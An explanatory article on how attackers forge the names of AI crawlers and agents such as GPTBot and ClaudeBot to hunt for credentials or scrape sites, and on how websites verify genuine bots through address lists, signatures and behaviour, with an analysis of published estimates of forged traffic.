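# Impersonation of AI agents and how websites verify genuine bots

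## How automated visitors identify themselves to a website

On the web, impersonating an AI agent means sending requests to a website under the name of a bot that somebody else runs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs bots called GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs ClaudeBot and Claude-User. Many websites let in bots with these names when they would block an unknown program. But the name is only a line of text that the visiting program supplies, so any program can send it. To check whether a visitor really is GPTBot, a website owner has to look at something harder to copy, such as the network address behind the request, a cryptographic signature, or the visitor's behaviour. When an agent does damage, the name in the server's log may also be the first clue to its operator, the company or person that runs the bot and answers for its traffic.

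### What one request tells a site

A program that wants a web page (the client) connects to the site's server and sends a short text in a format called HTTP. Cut down to four lines, a request from GPTBot might look like this:

```
GET /articles/tides.html HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4
Accept: text/html
```

The first line contains the path of the page the client is requesting. The lines below it are headers. Host gives the name of the site, since one server may hold many, and Accept lists the formats the client can handle. The User-Agent header contains the user agent string, in which the client identifies itself. The real string, as OpenAI documents it, ends with a link to a page about the bot.

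HTTP does not verify the user agent string. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, notes in its developer documentation that "any HTTP client can send any User-Agent string." The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, designed the field for more modest uses. According to its *HTTP Semantics*, servers use the field to trace compatibility problems, adapt pages to the limits of particular software, and count browsers. If one program masquerades as another, the standard allows the server to assume that the user wants pages made for the other program.

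Genuine bots also use other products' names in their user-agent strings. GPTBot's string begins with Mozilla and AppleWebKit, both names from browsers. The IETF discourages developers from copying other products' names to signal compatibility, but the practice is old and nearly universal. A site that looks for GPTBot in its logs therefore searches for that name within a longer string, so a forger only has to include the name.

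The other headers are also the client's own claims. Referer gives the page that supposedly led the visitor to the site, and Accept-Language gives the languages the user supposedly reads. A From header can carry the email address of the person in charge of a robot, so that a site owner can complain. The IETF recommends that robots send it but warns servers not to use it for access control, because anyone who sees the request or the log can read the address. A client can give a false name and still get the page it wants, but if it requests a different path, the server will send a different page. The requested path is therefore decent evidence of what the visitor is after.

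### The source address

The site also learns the sender's IP address, which is not in those four lines. Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet carries this address. Software can write a false address there. Touch (2007) pointed out in *Defending TCP Against Spoofing Attacks* that anyone with full control of a machine can trivially produce a packet with any header they like.

Forging the source address of most web connections is difficult because the client needs a reply that the server sends to that address. These connections run over TCP, a protocol that begins with a three-step handshake. The client sends an opening packet, and the server sends a 32-bit number to the address given in that packet. The client must acknowledge the number before it can send any HTTP text. A client that gave someone else's address never receives the number and must guess it, with odds of about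 one in 4.3 billion if the server picks it unpredictably.

Some servers used to choose predictable sequence numbers. In 1985 Morris described an attack, summarised in an IETF memo, in which the attacker silenced a machine that the server trusted, borrowed its address and completed the handshake by predicting the number, without seeing the server's replies. *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* (Gont and Bellovin, 2012) specifies a way to generate the numbers that makes such guesses much less likely to succeed. The attack would not help a scraper anyway, because the server would send the page to the address's real owner. Someone who controls part of the route between client and server can intercept the page, but gaining that control is much harder than editing a header.

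The source address is good evidence of where a connection comes from but weaker evidence of who is using it. Cloudflare notes that many people may share one address through a privacy proxy or a VPN (a service that relays its customers' traffic), several companies may share one on the same hosting infrastructure, and a service's addresses change over time.

Large operators send requests from many addresses at once and describe those addresses in blocks, using CIDR (Classless Inter-Domain Routing) notation. An address in IPv4, the older and still common format, is 32 bits long and is written as four numbers from 0 to 255. A CIDR block is written as an address, a slash, and the number of leading bits that all addresses in the block share. In 192.0.2.0/24 the first 24 bits are fixed and 8 are free, so the block holds $2^8 = 256$ addresses, from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. A block ending in /n holds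 $2^{32-n}$ addresses, so a larger number after the slash makes a smaller block. For example, 192.0.2.16/28 holds only 16 addresses and ends at 192.0.2.31. The newer IPv6 format works the same way with 128 bits. To test whether a visitor belongs to a block, a server compares the leading bits of the visitor's address with those of the block, which takes almost no time. OpenAI publishes a separate file of address ranges, known as a published address list, for each of its bots.

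### Crawlers, fetchers and browser agents

AI companies send out several sorts of bot, and what counts as normal behaviour differs between them.

A crawler fetches pages on its own schedule, for training or for a search index. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather content that may go into training its models, and a second crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search features. A site can allow one and block the other.

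A user-triggered fetcher gets a page because a person asked an assistant something. Anthropic explains that Claude may visit websites under the name Claude-User when someone asks it a question.

A browser agent operates a whole web browser for a person, and may sign in to accounts or buy things. One example is the Cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, OpenAI encourages partner sites to let this browser through at sign-in and checkout.

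Operators' own labels don't match these categories exactly. Google-Agent navigates sites and performs actions when a user asks, which makes it a browser agent, but Google lists it among its user-triggered fetchers. Google added it to that list on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*.

Traffic records give the division some support. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, looked at hourly requests across the network of Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites. Requests from the ChatGPT and Perplexity fetchers dropped at night in each region, as expected if people's questions trigger them, while the crawlers showed no daily rhythm. Claude-User, however, stayed active around the clock, which Lester took as a hint that people drive less of its traffic. Whatever the reason, a site can't use the hour of a visit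 to tell one kind of bot from another.

Browser agents are the hardest to recognise. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect them, explains that they run real browsers and do things that people normally do. The user agent string may not identify them. Google-Agent puts its own name into an otherwise ordinary Chrome string, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records requests from OpenAI's agent with a generic Chrome-like string and no distinguishing name. Only the signature headers in those requests identified the sender.

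### robots.txt

The oldest way for a site to address bots by name is a text file called robots.txt. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and Koster (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, turned it into a formal standard. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler that follows the standard downloads this file and looks for the group of rules under its own name, ignoring case. GPTBot's group bars it from the whole site. Any other crawler uses the group marked with an asterisk, which bars it from the drafts folder. If several rules match a page, the crawler follows the one with the longest matching path. If a server error prevents it from reading the file, it must treat the entire site as off limits.

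The crawler does all of this work. The server sends the file and, unless the owner has set up some other barrier, also sends the forbidden pages to any client that requests them. Koster writes that the rules "are not a form of access authorization." Owners who need to keep visitors out should use a security measure such as a password, especially since a list of forbidden paths shows everyone where those paths are.

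Robots.txt relies on crawlers to identify themselves honestly. The name a crawler declares determines which rules apply to it, so a file that allows GPTBot and blocks all other crawlers keeps out only those that give a different name. A site owner who wants to check compliance has to search the log for user agent strings, where a forged request (one that carries a bot's name but that the bot's operator did not send) looks the same as the operator violating the rules.

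Newer arrangements still depend on bots' names. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognise a general signal that sites can use to refuse AI training, but a robots.txt rule that mentions ClaudeBot overrides the signal.

Operators also disagree about whether bots sent by a person must obey robots.txt. Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that on 9 December 2025 the company dropped earlier wording that said the bot would comply. Anthropic promises that its bots honour the file and says site owners can use it to block Claude-User. A visit to a forbidden page under the name ChatGPT-User is therefore consistent with OpenAI's stated policy, while the same visit under the name Claude-User points to a forgery, a fault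 at Anthropic, or an out-of-date copy of the file.

### Why a trusted name is worth stealing

Sites also have defences that, unlike robots.txt, do not depend on the visitor's cooperation. They block suspicious clients, limit how many pages one visitor may fetch per minute, and set challenges such as CAPTCHAs, which are easy for people but hard for programs. Some put articles behind a paywall. Sites make exceptions to these defences for bots they want to admit.

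The AI companies that ask for these exceptions can offer something in return. A site that opts out of OAI-SearchBot can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a plain navigational link, so OpenAI recommends that owners allow the bot in robots.txt and accept requests from its published IP addresses. OpenAI's guidance for advertisers suggests that they work with their security teams to let its crawlers through each layer of protection, including commercial bot filters. Anchor Browser, which offers hosted browser sessions, describes the benefit of a recognised identity more bluntly. Its page on signing requests, *Cloudflare Web Bot Auth*, promises customers "access to protected content and avoiding bot detection."

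How much access an impersonator gains depends on what a site checks before making an exception for a bot. If the site allows every request whose user agent string contains GPTBot, any scraper can include that name and get the access the site gives OpenAI because of its reputation. A site that also checks the IP address or a signature does not grant that access on the string alone. Scrapers were impersonating Googlebot, Google's search crawler, well before there were AI bots to imitate. In response, Google recommended looking up the host name behind the address, a check that is still in use.

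Impersonation can also harm the operator whose name is forged, since its bot gets blamed for the traffic. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group, which was set up to work on authenticating bots, lists protection against impersonation and reputation damage as a goal that bots and websites share.

### Four questions about a visitor

Discussions of bot verification often confuse identification, authentication, authorisation and trust. Suppose a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot requests an article behind a paywall. Identification is the visitor's claim about who it is, which it makes in the user agent string and which may be false. Authentication is proof of that claim, and it requires something an impostor could not produce. Authorisation is the site owner's decision about whether the visitor may have the article. Trust is the expectation that the visitor will behave well once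 it has access, for example by keeping to a reasonable pace or using the text only as promised. Checks made before granting access cannot establish trust, though a record of past conduct helps.

Identification, proof of identity and authorisation can occur separately. The name Claude-Web, for example, provides only identification. Anthropic has published neither a purpose for it nor a way to verify it, so, as Known Agents' *What is Claude-Web?* warns, any client can claim the name and a match in the log "is only a clue." A site can also authorise a visitor without identifying it, as a cinema does when it admits whoever holds a ticket. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system in which a site can tell wanted from unwanted traffic, and cap its rate, without tying a request to a particular sender. A bot can also prove its identity to a site that has never heard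 of it, or to one that knows it and does not want to serve it.

Of the four, authentication is the one technology can do the most about. A bot could use a password, but Cloudflare considers such secrets impractical at scale because the bot's developer would have to arrange a separate one with every website it visits.

Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared secret. The operator generates two linked keys, keeps the private key to itself and publishes the other. From the private key and a message, software computes a signature:

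$$\text{signature} = \text{Sign}(\text{private key}, \text{message})$$

Anyone with the public key can then run a second calculation, Verify(public key, message, signature), which succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the message has not changed since. There is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so a website can check signatures without being able to make them.

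A bot signs chosen parts of its HTTP request. In Cloudflare's example, the signature covers the website's name and an expiry time, so it fails at any other site and a stolen signature works only until it expires. A valid signature links a request only to a key, and anyone can generate a key, so the site still has to find out whose key it is. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF's current draft, addresses this with a key directory, which is a web address where the operator publishes its public keys, and a header in each request that directs the site there.

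## What attackers do under the names of AI bots

Most of the impersonation that observers described in detail in 2026 came from programs looking for passwords and keys. They requested files that should not be on a public web server, especially the `.env` file, where an application keeps its database passwords and cloud account keys. A developer who uploads a whole project folder can publish this file by accident, and the server then sends it to anyone who requests the right path. In one large case, the attackers instead tried stolen passwords on a sign-in page. Fake AI apps and advertisements use the same brands, but they are a different fraud because they deceive people rather than websites.

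### Six names in one second

A small case shows the basic pattern. On 16 May 2026, a single IP address sent axilog.io thirteen requests for configuration files and secrets within one second, according to SpeyTech's *One IP, Six Crawler Identities, One Second* (2026). The requests used the names ClaudeBot, GPTBot, PerplexityBot, YandexBot, Baiduspider and bingbot. A different company runs each bot, so at most one of the names can have been genuine, and none of the companies has a reason to send its crawler looking for secrets.

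The site owner could see this because all the requests came from one place. A sender with hundreds of addresses can spread the names across them so that no single address looks odd.

### The scanners that GreyNoise recorded

GreyNoise, a security company that studies traffic reaching its sensors across the internet, reported on 28 August 2026 that scanners (programs that try many sites in search of a weakness) were using the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners requested `.env` files, cloud access keys, private keys and password stores. PPC Land adds that GreyNoise linked the activity to attempts to exploit a flaw in Vite, a tool for building websites, that lets visitors read files the owner never meant to publish.

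The best evidence concerns six of the names, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. GreyNoise grouped requests by client fingerprint, a value computed from how a client's software forms its connection or headers. A fingerprint identifies the software but not the machine or its owner. Between 28 July and 23 August, requests under all six names had the same fingerprint and came from the same 824 IP addresses. *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026) reproduces a GreyNoise chart in which the request counts for the six names are within 0.2% of each other. A program working evenly through a list of names would produce such similar counts, which four competing companies would not do by coincidence.

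The 824 addresses were spread across 795 separate /24 networks of 256 addresses each, so a site that tried to stop the scanners by blocking whole networks would have had to block more than 200,000 addresses. Limiting the number of requests per address would probably not have helped much either. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions under the name Google-Extended. If that is the Google name among the six, as seems likely, the six together made about 1.6 million sessions. That is roughly 1,900 per address over 27 days, or 70 a day, spread across GreyNoise's many sensors.

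GreyNoise compared the 824 addresses with the lists that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon publish, and found no matches. A mismatch alone doesn't prove that a request is fake, because the operator may have left some of its own addresses off its list. For that to explain these requests, several companies would have to have omitted the same addresses and be using the same software to look for private keys.

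The scanners also never requested robots.txt under any of the six names. The genuine ClaudeBot, which GreyNoise measured in the same way over the same weeks, requested robots.txt more than any other path, at 12% of its traffic, and never requested a credential file. Crawlers keep a copy of robots.txt for a while, so a single visit without a request for it is weak evidence of impersonation, and GreyNoise advises site owners to judge over several days.

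Google-Extended is a robots.txt token that site owners use to keep their content out of Google's AI training. Google explains in its documentation that the token has no separate user agent string. Since Google's crawlers never use the name in their requests, all 263,849 sessions that did were forged, whatever address they came from. Whoever built the scanner may have copied a list of robots.txt entries without checking which ones were actual bots. A site can block every visitor that calls itself Google-Extended without blocking a real Google crawler.

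The scanners imitated the other bots with varying accuracy. Their false ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's character for character, so no rule based on the string could tell the two apart. They used two Amazon crawler names even more often, but in strings that differ from the ones Amazon documents, so a site that compared the whole string would have caught them.

GreyNoise saw only the requests. It did not establish whether any server returned a file or whether any organisation lost data, and it has not said who was responsible. The shared fingerprint suggests that the requests came from the same software, which one group or several could have been running. GreyNoise's post names DeepSeek among the impersonated companies, but PPC Land noticed that DeepSeek is not one of the four companies behind the six matched names and that the post never lists all eight. The evidence for the other names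 is therefore weaker than the evidence for those six.

### What happens when a server hands over a key

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment that shows some of what GreyNoise's sensors could not. It used a small set of honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers, and began to produce results the day after GreyNoise's report. The honeypots offered `.env` files containing what looked like keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Each key was a canary token, which gave access to nothing and raised an alarm when somebody tried to use it.

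On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of these keys. Within ten seconds, software on the same machine was trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's paid service for using AI models. Replacing the keys every night would have been hours too late to prevent this. The software made nineteen calls to one of the cheapest models, and Amazon's system refused them all because the decoy account denied every action.

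Similar visits followed until 3 September, from six addresses in Google's cloud. In each run, the software tried a list of likely file locations, using between 43 and 473 different user agent strings. These included GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and other AI names, as well as outdated desktop and phone browsers. GrokBot, the name of the crawler run by Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared in every run. Google-Extended also appeared, which may mean the visits were connected to the scanners GreyNoise saw, or only that two people copied the same public list of names.

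hrbrmstr offers three explanations for the calls to a cheap model. The thieves may have been testing keys before selling them, looking for AI computing power that somebody else would pay for, or finding out what else each key could open. The refused calls cannot settle which. The number of stolen keys is 52 in the body of the post and 53 in its summary, and hrbrmstr could not tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing a tool. The last theft is also incomplete, since the machine that used the key on 3 September does not appear in the honeypots' own logs.

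### Other sightings of the same hunt

Known Agents, a service that tracks automated visitors across websites, had already warned of an active campaign. Antipov (2026), in *Выдает себя за ChatGPT, а сам ищет пароли на вашем сайте* (roughly, "It poses as ChatGPT while looking for passwords on your site"), reported on 15 August that forgeries of several bots' names had jumped at the start of the month. The timing fits GreyNoise's record, in which almost all the traffic under the six names came in August. Known Agents calls a request forged if it uses a known bot's name and fails that bot's check, so strictly it counts unmatched requests. However, an innocent explanation is unlikely because the files these visitors sought included the settings and credentials of AI coding assistants, some in exactly the locations that the visitors to hrbrmstr's decoys tried two weeks later.

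Fastly, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, reported the largest count in *AI Bot Cosplay* (October 2026). It found over 6 million requests for `.env` files, credentials, Git metadata and other private files from clients posing as AI crawlers. Git stores the history of a software project, so a copy of its folder on a public server may expose passwords that the developers deleted long ago. One scanner can try hundreds of paths on every site it visits, so the 6 million requests could come from many attackers or very few. The total cannot be added to GreyNoise's, because GreyNoise counted sessions rather than requests and both companies may have seen some of the same scanners.

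Later the same month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* that a scanner had used the names of 32 AI bots, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, while searching for credentials, private keys and cloud configuration files. The finding came from Cequence, which sells bot protection. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* attributes the activity to a single actor and reports it at 48% of the affected organisations. Because that percentage covers only organisations that already had the problem, it does not show how likely the scanner is to visit an ordinary site.

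All these companies sell defences against the activity they count, and Fastly recommends its own filtering rules in its post. Still, there is little doubt that the activity is real. GreyNoise published the 824 addresses so that site owners can search for them in their own logs, and hrbrmstr separately observed the same behaviour using decoys.

### Stolen passwords under an agent's name

In the marketplace case, also from Cequence's data, the attackers were instead credential stuffing, which means trying large numbers of username and password pairs stolen elsewhere in the hope that people have reused their passwords. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error.

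The visits averaged 41 a minute, day and night, and totaled about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. This compares one target with a sample of other sites, so it cannot be used to estimate what proportion of agent traffic is false.

The errors suggest that the attackers did not get into any accounts on these visits. Pogorelec does not say whether the errors meant that the passwords were wrong or that the marketplace had turned the visitors away before checking them. The article also does not name the marketplace or the agent, so the agent's operator has no public way to confirm that the traffic was not its own. The pattern of the visits is still persuasive evidence of impersonation, because people who shop through an assistant also look at products, and some of them log in successfully.

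### What the attacker gains from the name

A server that exposes a `.env` file by mistake will send it to any client, so an attacker looking for secrets does not need to pose as GPTBot to read it. Using GPTBot's name can only help the attacker get past defenses in front of the server, such as a filter that blocks unknown programs but allows familiar crawlers.

Many sites would accept a request sent under a false AI bot name. DataDome (2026), another seller of bot protection, sent requests with a false ChatGPT-style user agent string to about 700,000 sites, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged them. This shows that few sites check the name, but not that using it helped the requests get through, because a site with no bot defences would have served them under any name. Measuring the benefit would require sending each site a second request under an unknown name and comparing the results.

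Changing names also helps scanners avoid rate limits. Some sites count requests by user agent string and slow down requests with any string that appears too often. According to hrbrmstr, a scanner that changes its string with every request looks like many different visitors under such a rule. Any large set of names would work, including browser names. The software behind GreyNoise's fingerprint used more than 1,500 strings in 90 days, most of them from ordinary browsers, which suggests that AI names were a small addition to an older practice of posing as browsers.

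The last benefit to an attacker hunting for secrets is that site owners are used to seeing crawlers in their logs and may skip over an entry that says ClaudeBot. Automatic labels can reinforce this habit. In GreyNoise's data, almost every forged session carried the same "Web Crawler" label as genuine crawler traffic. An owner who looks at the requested path will not be fooled, because a genuine crawler has no reason to request a private key.

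These attacks do not require the disguise. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (July 2026) reviewed 14 days of logs from one small web host. The logs contained about 200 requests aimed at AI tools, including some for coding assistants' credential files, although the server ran none of those tools. Santander Pelaez mentions no false AI bot names. Scanners were evidently looking for the new files anyway, and adding a few well-known bot names to their software takes little effort. hrbrmstr's decoys cannot show whether the names get attackers more files, because a decoy gives its files to everyone.

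The name an attacker uses matters more at a sign-in page. A crawler only reads, so GPTBot would look out of place signing in, while a browser agent may have a customer's permission to do so. Pogorelec describes a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, in which about one in seven went beyond reading and comparing products to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. A site that wants those customers can't refuse all automated sign-ins.

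TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports the same argument from the security company Radware, whose researchers found malicious bots posing as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in agent mode. Genuine agents need permission to send POST requests, which are HTTP requests that submit data such as a password or an order. Sites could once let well-known bots read pages but not submit anything. If a site lifts that restriction for every visitor using an agent's name, password thieves who use the name can submit data too. They could gain much more than an attacker hunting for secrets, although the potential gain was evidently not enough at the marketplace.

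Attackers impersonate AI crawlers to scrape sites, which means copying their content in bulk. A trusted crawler's name is supposed to give them access to the articles they want. HUMAN Security found that attackers clearly prefer to impersonate one type of crawler. Scraping is the hardest of these abuses to spot from the pages requested, because the impostor reads articles just as the real crawler would. A publisher that finds "GPTBot" in a forbidden folder is likely to complain to OpenAI, but few would believe that OpenAI had sent a crawler to steal their database password.

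A scraper benefits from using an AI bot's name only on sites that welcome AI bots. Cequence urges companies to welcome them so that the companies stay visible in AI assistants' answers, but many publishers block them, and on those sites an AI bot's name makes a scraper more likely to be blocked. PPC Land recalls that in August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of the opposite disguise, crawling sites under the name of an ordinary browser. Googlebot's name is safer for an impostor because few sites are willing to disappear from Google's search results, and it was still the name impostors used most in the Known Agents data that Antipov reported.

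## How much traffic under AI bot names is forged

Published estimates of the share of AI bot traffic that is forged range from less than 1% to 82%. Most of the variation comes from where researchers measured traffic and which total they used to calculate the percentage. The rest comes from how they classified requests as forged, which is harder to resolve.

A server log doesn't record who really sent a request, so nobody counts forged requests directly. Estimates are based on unmatched requests, which carry a bot's name but fail an identity check, usually because the source address is missing from the operator's published list. This count can be too high because genuine requests go unmatched if the list is incomplete, or too low because forged requests can pass if the list is out of date. For example, if OpenAI gives up a rented address but leaves it on the list, the next customer to rent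 it can forge the bot's name and pass.

### The estimates side by side

The most detailed count is HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025). The company, which sells bot detection, examined requests made to its customers' sites under the names of 16 AI crawlers and fetchers from 16 to 29 July 2025. It counted a request as spoofed if the user agent string matched the operator's documentation but the source address or network did not. On average, 5.7% of requests were spoofed, with a daily peak of 7.7%.

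DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), from another seller of bot detection, gives much lower rates. In February 2026, nearly 2.4% of requests under PerplexityBot's name were false, the highest rate of any AI bot. Meta-ExternalAgent had the most false requests, at 16.4 million, followed by ChatGPT-User with 7.9 million. DataDome doesn't explain how it decided which requests were false.

DataDome's later figures do not update that estimate. *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) warns that forgery of well-known names "remains active" but gives no count. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the third-quarter report and also gives no forged share. AI agent traffic rose 41.5% that quarter to nearly 25 billion requests, of which two Meta crawlers sent 12.4 billion, so an overall forged percentage would largely reflect traffic under Meta's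 names.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers more than 5,000 websites that use the company's tracking tools. It checks identity by address list or by signature, depending on the bot. Antipov reported that in mid-August 2026, requests that used Googlebot's name but failed this check made up about 0.5% of all traffic. The share was about 0.1% each for ChatGPT-User, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot and ClaudeBot. By early November, it was 0.4% for Googlebot and 0.2% for ChatGPT-User.

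Forrester's *81.8% of My "AI Assistant" Traffic Was Fake* is at the other extreme. Forrester checked two weeks of logs from one newly launched website in mid-2026. Of the 33 requests that used the names of user-triggered fetchers, only six came from addresses on the operators' lists. Forrester does not sell bot detection, but the site belongs to a business concerned with how AI assistants use web pages.

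| Source | Where and when | Share of what | Test | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | Customers' sites, July 2025 | Requests under 16 AI bot names | Name plus documented address or network | 5.7% |
| DataDome | Over 400 companies, February 2026 | Requests under one bot's name | Not stated | 2.4% at most |
| Known Agents | Over 5,000 sites, August 2026 | All page views, including people's | Address or signature | About 0.1% for each of five AI names |
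| Forrester | One new site, mid-2026 | 33 requests under fetchers' names | Published address lists | 81.8% |

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* that 79% of 300 leaders surveyed at US financial firms said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. This figure doesn't measure how much traffic is forged, because a firm that noticed one forged request in a year counts the same as a firm that received a million.

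### Small sites and large denominators

Scanners visit a website whether or not it has any readers, while ChatGPT-User visits only when someone's question leads there. A new site therefore receives forged requests before genuine ones. If Forrester's log had also contained 6,000 genuine fetches, the 27 unmatched ones would have made up about 0.4% of the total.

The 27 requests look forged, since some asked for private files such as `.env.production` and `secrets.yaml`. But a single scanner could have sent them all in a few seconds, so the 81.8% figure may reflect only one visitor's behaviour. Forrester warns against basing any theory on such a small sample.

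In the same log, twenty requests carried the name of CCBot, the crawler of the nonprofit web archive Common Crawl, but none came from its published addresses. Four addresses had host names belonging to somebody else. The other sixteen had no host name, so Forrester's script left them undecided. Forrester then did not find the site in Common Crawl's three latest monthly archives, and traced every address to ordinary rented hosting in several countries. Together these findings make a good case that all twenty requests were forged. Forrester reached no verdict on the 24 of 36 PerplexityBot requests that failed verification, because Perplexity has a record of fetching pages from addresses outside its own lists.

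Known Agents' figures look tiny mainly because they are shares of all page views. For example, if requests under the name ChatGPT-User make up 1% of a site's page views, and unmatched requests under that name make up 0.2%, then a fifth of the requests under that name have failed the check. Comparing the 0.2% directly with HUMAN Security's 5.7% would make the problem look almost thirty times smaller.

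The index also gives every site equal weight. If one site has a million page views, of which 1,000 are unmatched, and another has 100, of which 10 are unmatched, the average of the two rates is about 5%. Pooling the page views, as a security company usually does with its customers' traffic, gives 0.1%. Both figures are correct, but the average is a better guide to what a typical site owner can expect, since the pooled rate describes the traffic as a whole.

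A two-week sample taken during the early-August jump that Antipov described would also have produced very different results from one taken in July. During the jump, failed requests under one name at times approached 1.4% of all traffic, and several other names reached 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Who sent the two million requests?

HUMAN Security's study avoids most of these problems because it has a large sample, a sensible denominator and a stated test. Its weak point is that nearly all the failures came under one name, ChatGPT-User. The company counted about 2.0 million unmatched requests a day under that name and 10.1 million verified ones, a failure rate of 16.5%. All 16 names together had only slightly more than 2 million unmatched requests a day. The overall failure rate of 5.7% therefore implies roughly 25 million requests a day under the other 15 names, of which probably fewer than 1% failed.

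Well over 99% of the unmatched ChatGPT-User requests came from the Microsoft cloud network that OpenAI's real fetcher uses. HUMAN Security takes this as a sign of skilled attackers who rent machines close to OpenAI's because some sites check only which network a visitor comes from, or whether its address resembles a listed one. For example, OpenAI's list included 40.84.221.208/28 and 40.84.221.224/28, and more than 14,000 unmatched requests came from 40.84.221.0, which is outside both blocks.

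An incomplete list would produce a similar pattern. Cloud companies generally assign addresses from shared pools, so a customer that expands may well receive new addresses near its old ones. If OpenAI had begun using such addresses before listing them, or if HUMAN Security's copy of the list was out of date, genuine requests would have failed the check despite coming from the expected network and from addresses close to the listed ones. The study does not report how complete the list was, but it advises site owners to refresh their copies regularly because operators move their infrastructure.

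The effect is easy to calculate. Let $V$ be the verified requests per day and $m$ the share of genuine requests that come from addresses missing from the list. Then the number of genuine requests that fail the check is

$$V \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

If $V$ is 10.1 million and the list misses 5% of genuine traffic ($m$ = 5%), about 0.53 million of the 2.0 million unmatched requests would be genuine, and the overall forged share would fall from 5.7% to roughly 4%. If the list misses 10%, about 1.12 million would be genuine, more than half, and the forged share would fall to a little under 3%. For all 2.0 million to be genuine, the list would have to miss 16.5% of genuine traffic, or about one request in six.

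HUMAN Security says its product blocked 99.89% of the traffic it classed as spoofed. If the list missed 5%, the product was blocking about half a million genuine fetches a day, each prompted by someone's question to ChatGPT.

The strongest evidence against a large omission is the nearly constant number of unmatched requests. Verified requests varied between about 9 and 12 million a day, presumably because ChatGPT use varied, while unmatched requests stayed near 2 million. If the unmatched requests were all genuine and the missing addresses sent a steady share of OpenAI's requests, the unmatched number should have varied between roughly 1.8 and 2.4 million, which would be visible on a chart. At $m$ = 5%, however, the genuine part would have varied by only about 0.16 million, which is easy to miss in a line that "hovers" around 2 million. OpenAI might also have kept a fixed group of unlisted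 machines constantly busy and sent only the varying remainder to the others, in which case even a larger omission could leave the line flat. An hourly chart would be more informative, since Lester found that genuine ChatGPT fetches drop at night in each region.

The pages requested also point towards scraping. Unmatched requests fetched one luxury property listing on a single site more than 54,000 times in two weeks, or about once every 22 seconds, and it is unlikely that so many people were asking ChatGPT about one house. They also fetched three earnings reports from one corporation between 31,000 and 43,000 times each, and an article about oversized avocados over 15,000 times.

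Still, repetition alone doesn't prove forgery, because a program can trigger requests from the genuine fetcher. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) sent questions to OpenAI's model through its programming interface, and the resulting page requests arrived under the name ChatGPT-User, so a customer could automate such questions without forging the name. The examples also cover little of the traffic. The largest cluster, property listings in one US city, accounts for 343,000 of some 28 million requests in the two weeks.

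The three addresses that HUMAN Security names as sources of nearby-address forgery all end in .0: 40.84.221.0, 74.7.35.0 and 74.7.36.0. A real machine can have such an address, but only one address in 256 ends that way. Some logging systems replace the last number with 0 to protect visitors' privacy. If that happened here, the entry 74.7.36.0 could stand for any address from 74.7.36.0 to 74.7.36.255, including 48 that the study quotes from OpenAI's list.

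The company can't have checked masked addresses throughout, because 10.1 million requests a day passed the check, and masked addresses would have fallen outside almost all of OpenAI's small ranges. Masking may have affected some customers' logs, only the printed examples, or nothing at all. If it affected only the printed examples, it did not change the counts. The three addresses together sent about 49,000 requests, so explaining them alone would not establish where the other millions came from.

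DataDome counted 7.9 million false ChatGPT-User requests, which is at most 280,000 a day, or about a seventh of HUMAN Security's count. The forged share must have been below PerplexityBot's 2.4%. Yet DataDome appears to have seen more traffic under the ChatGPT-User name than HUMAN Security did. The name made up 19.1% of the top AI agents' traffic in February, which suggests about 25 million requests a day. A large scraper may have stopped work between July 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI's address list may have improved, or DataDome may accept some unlisted addresses if the visitor behaves normally. The two companies also have different customers. Both profit from concern about forged bots, so that interest can't explain why DataDome found so many fewer.

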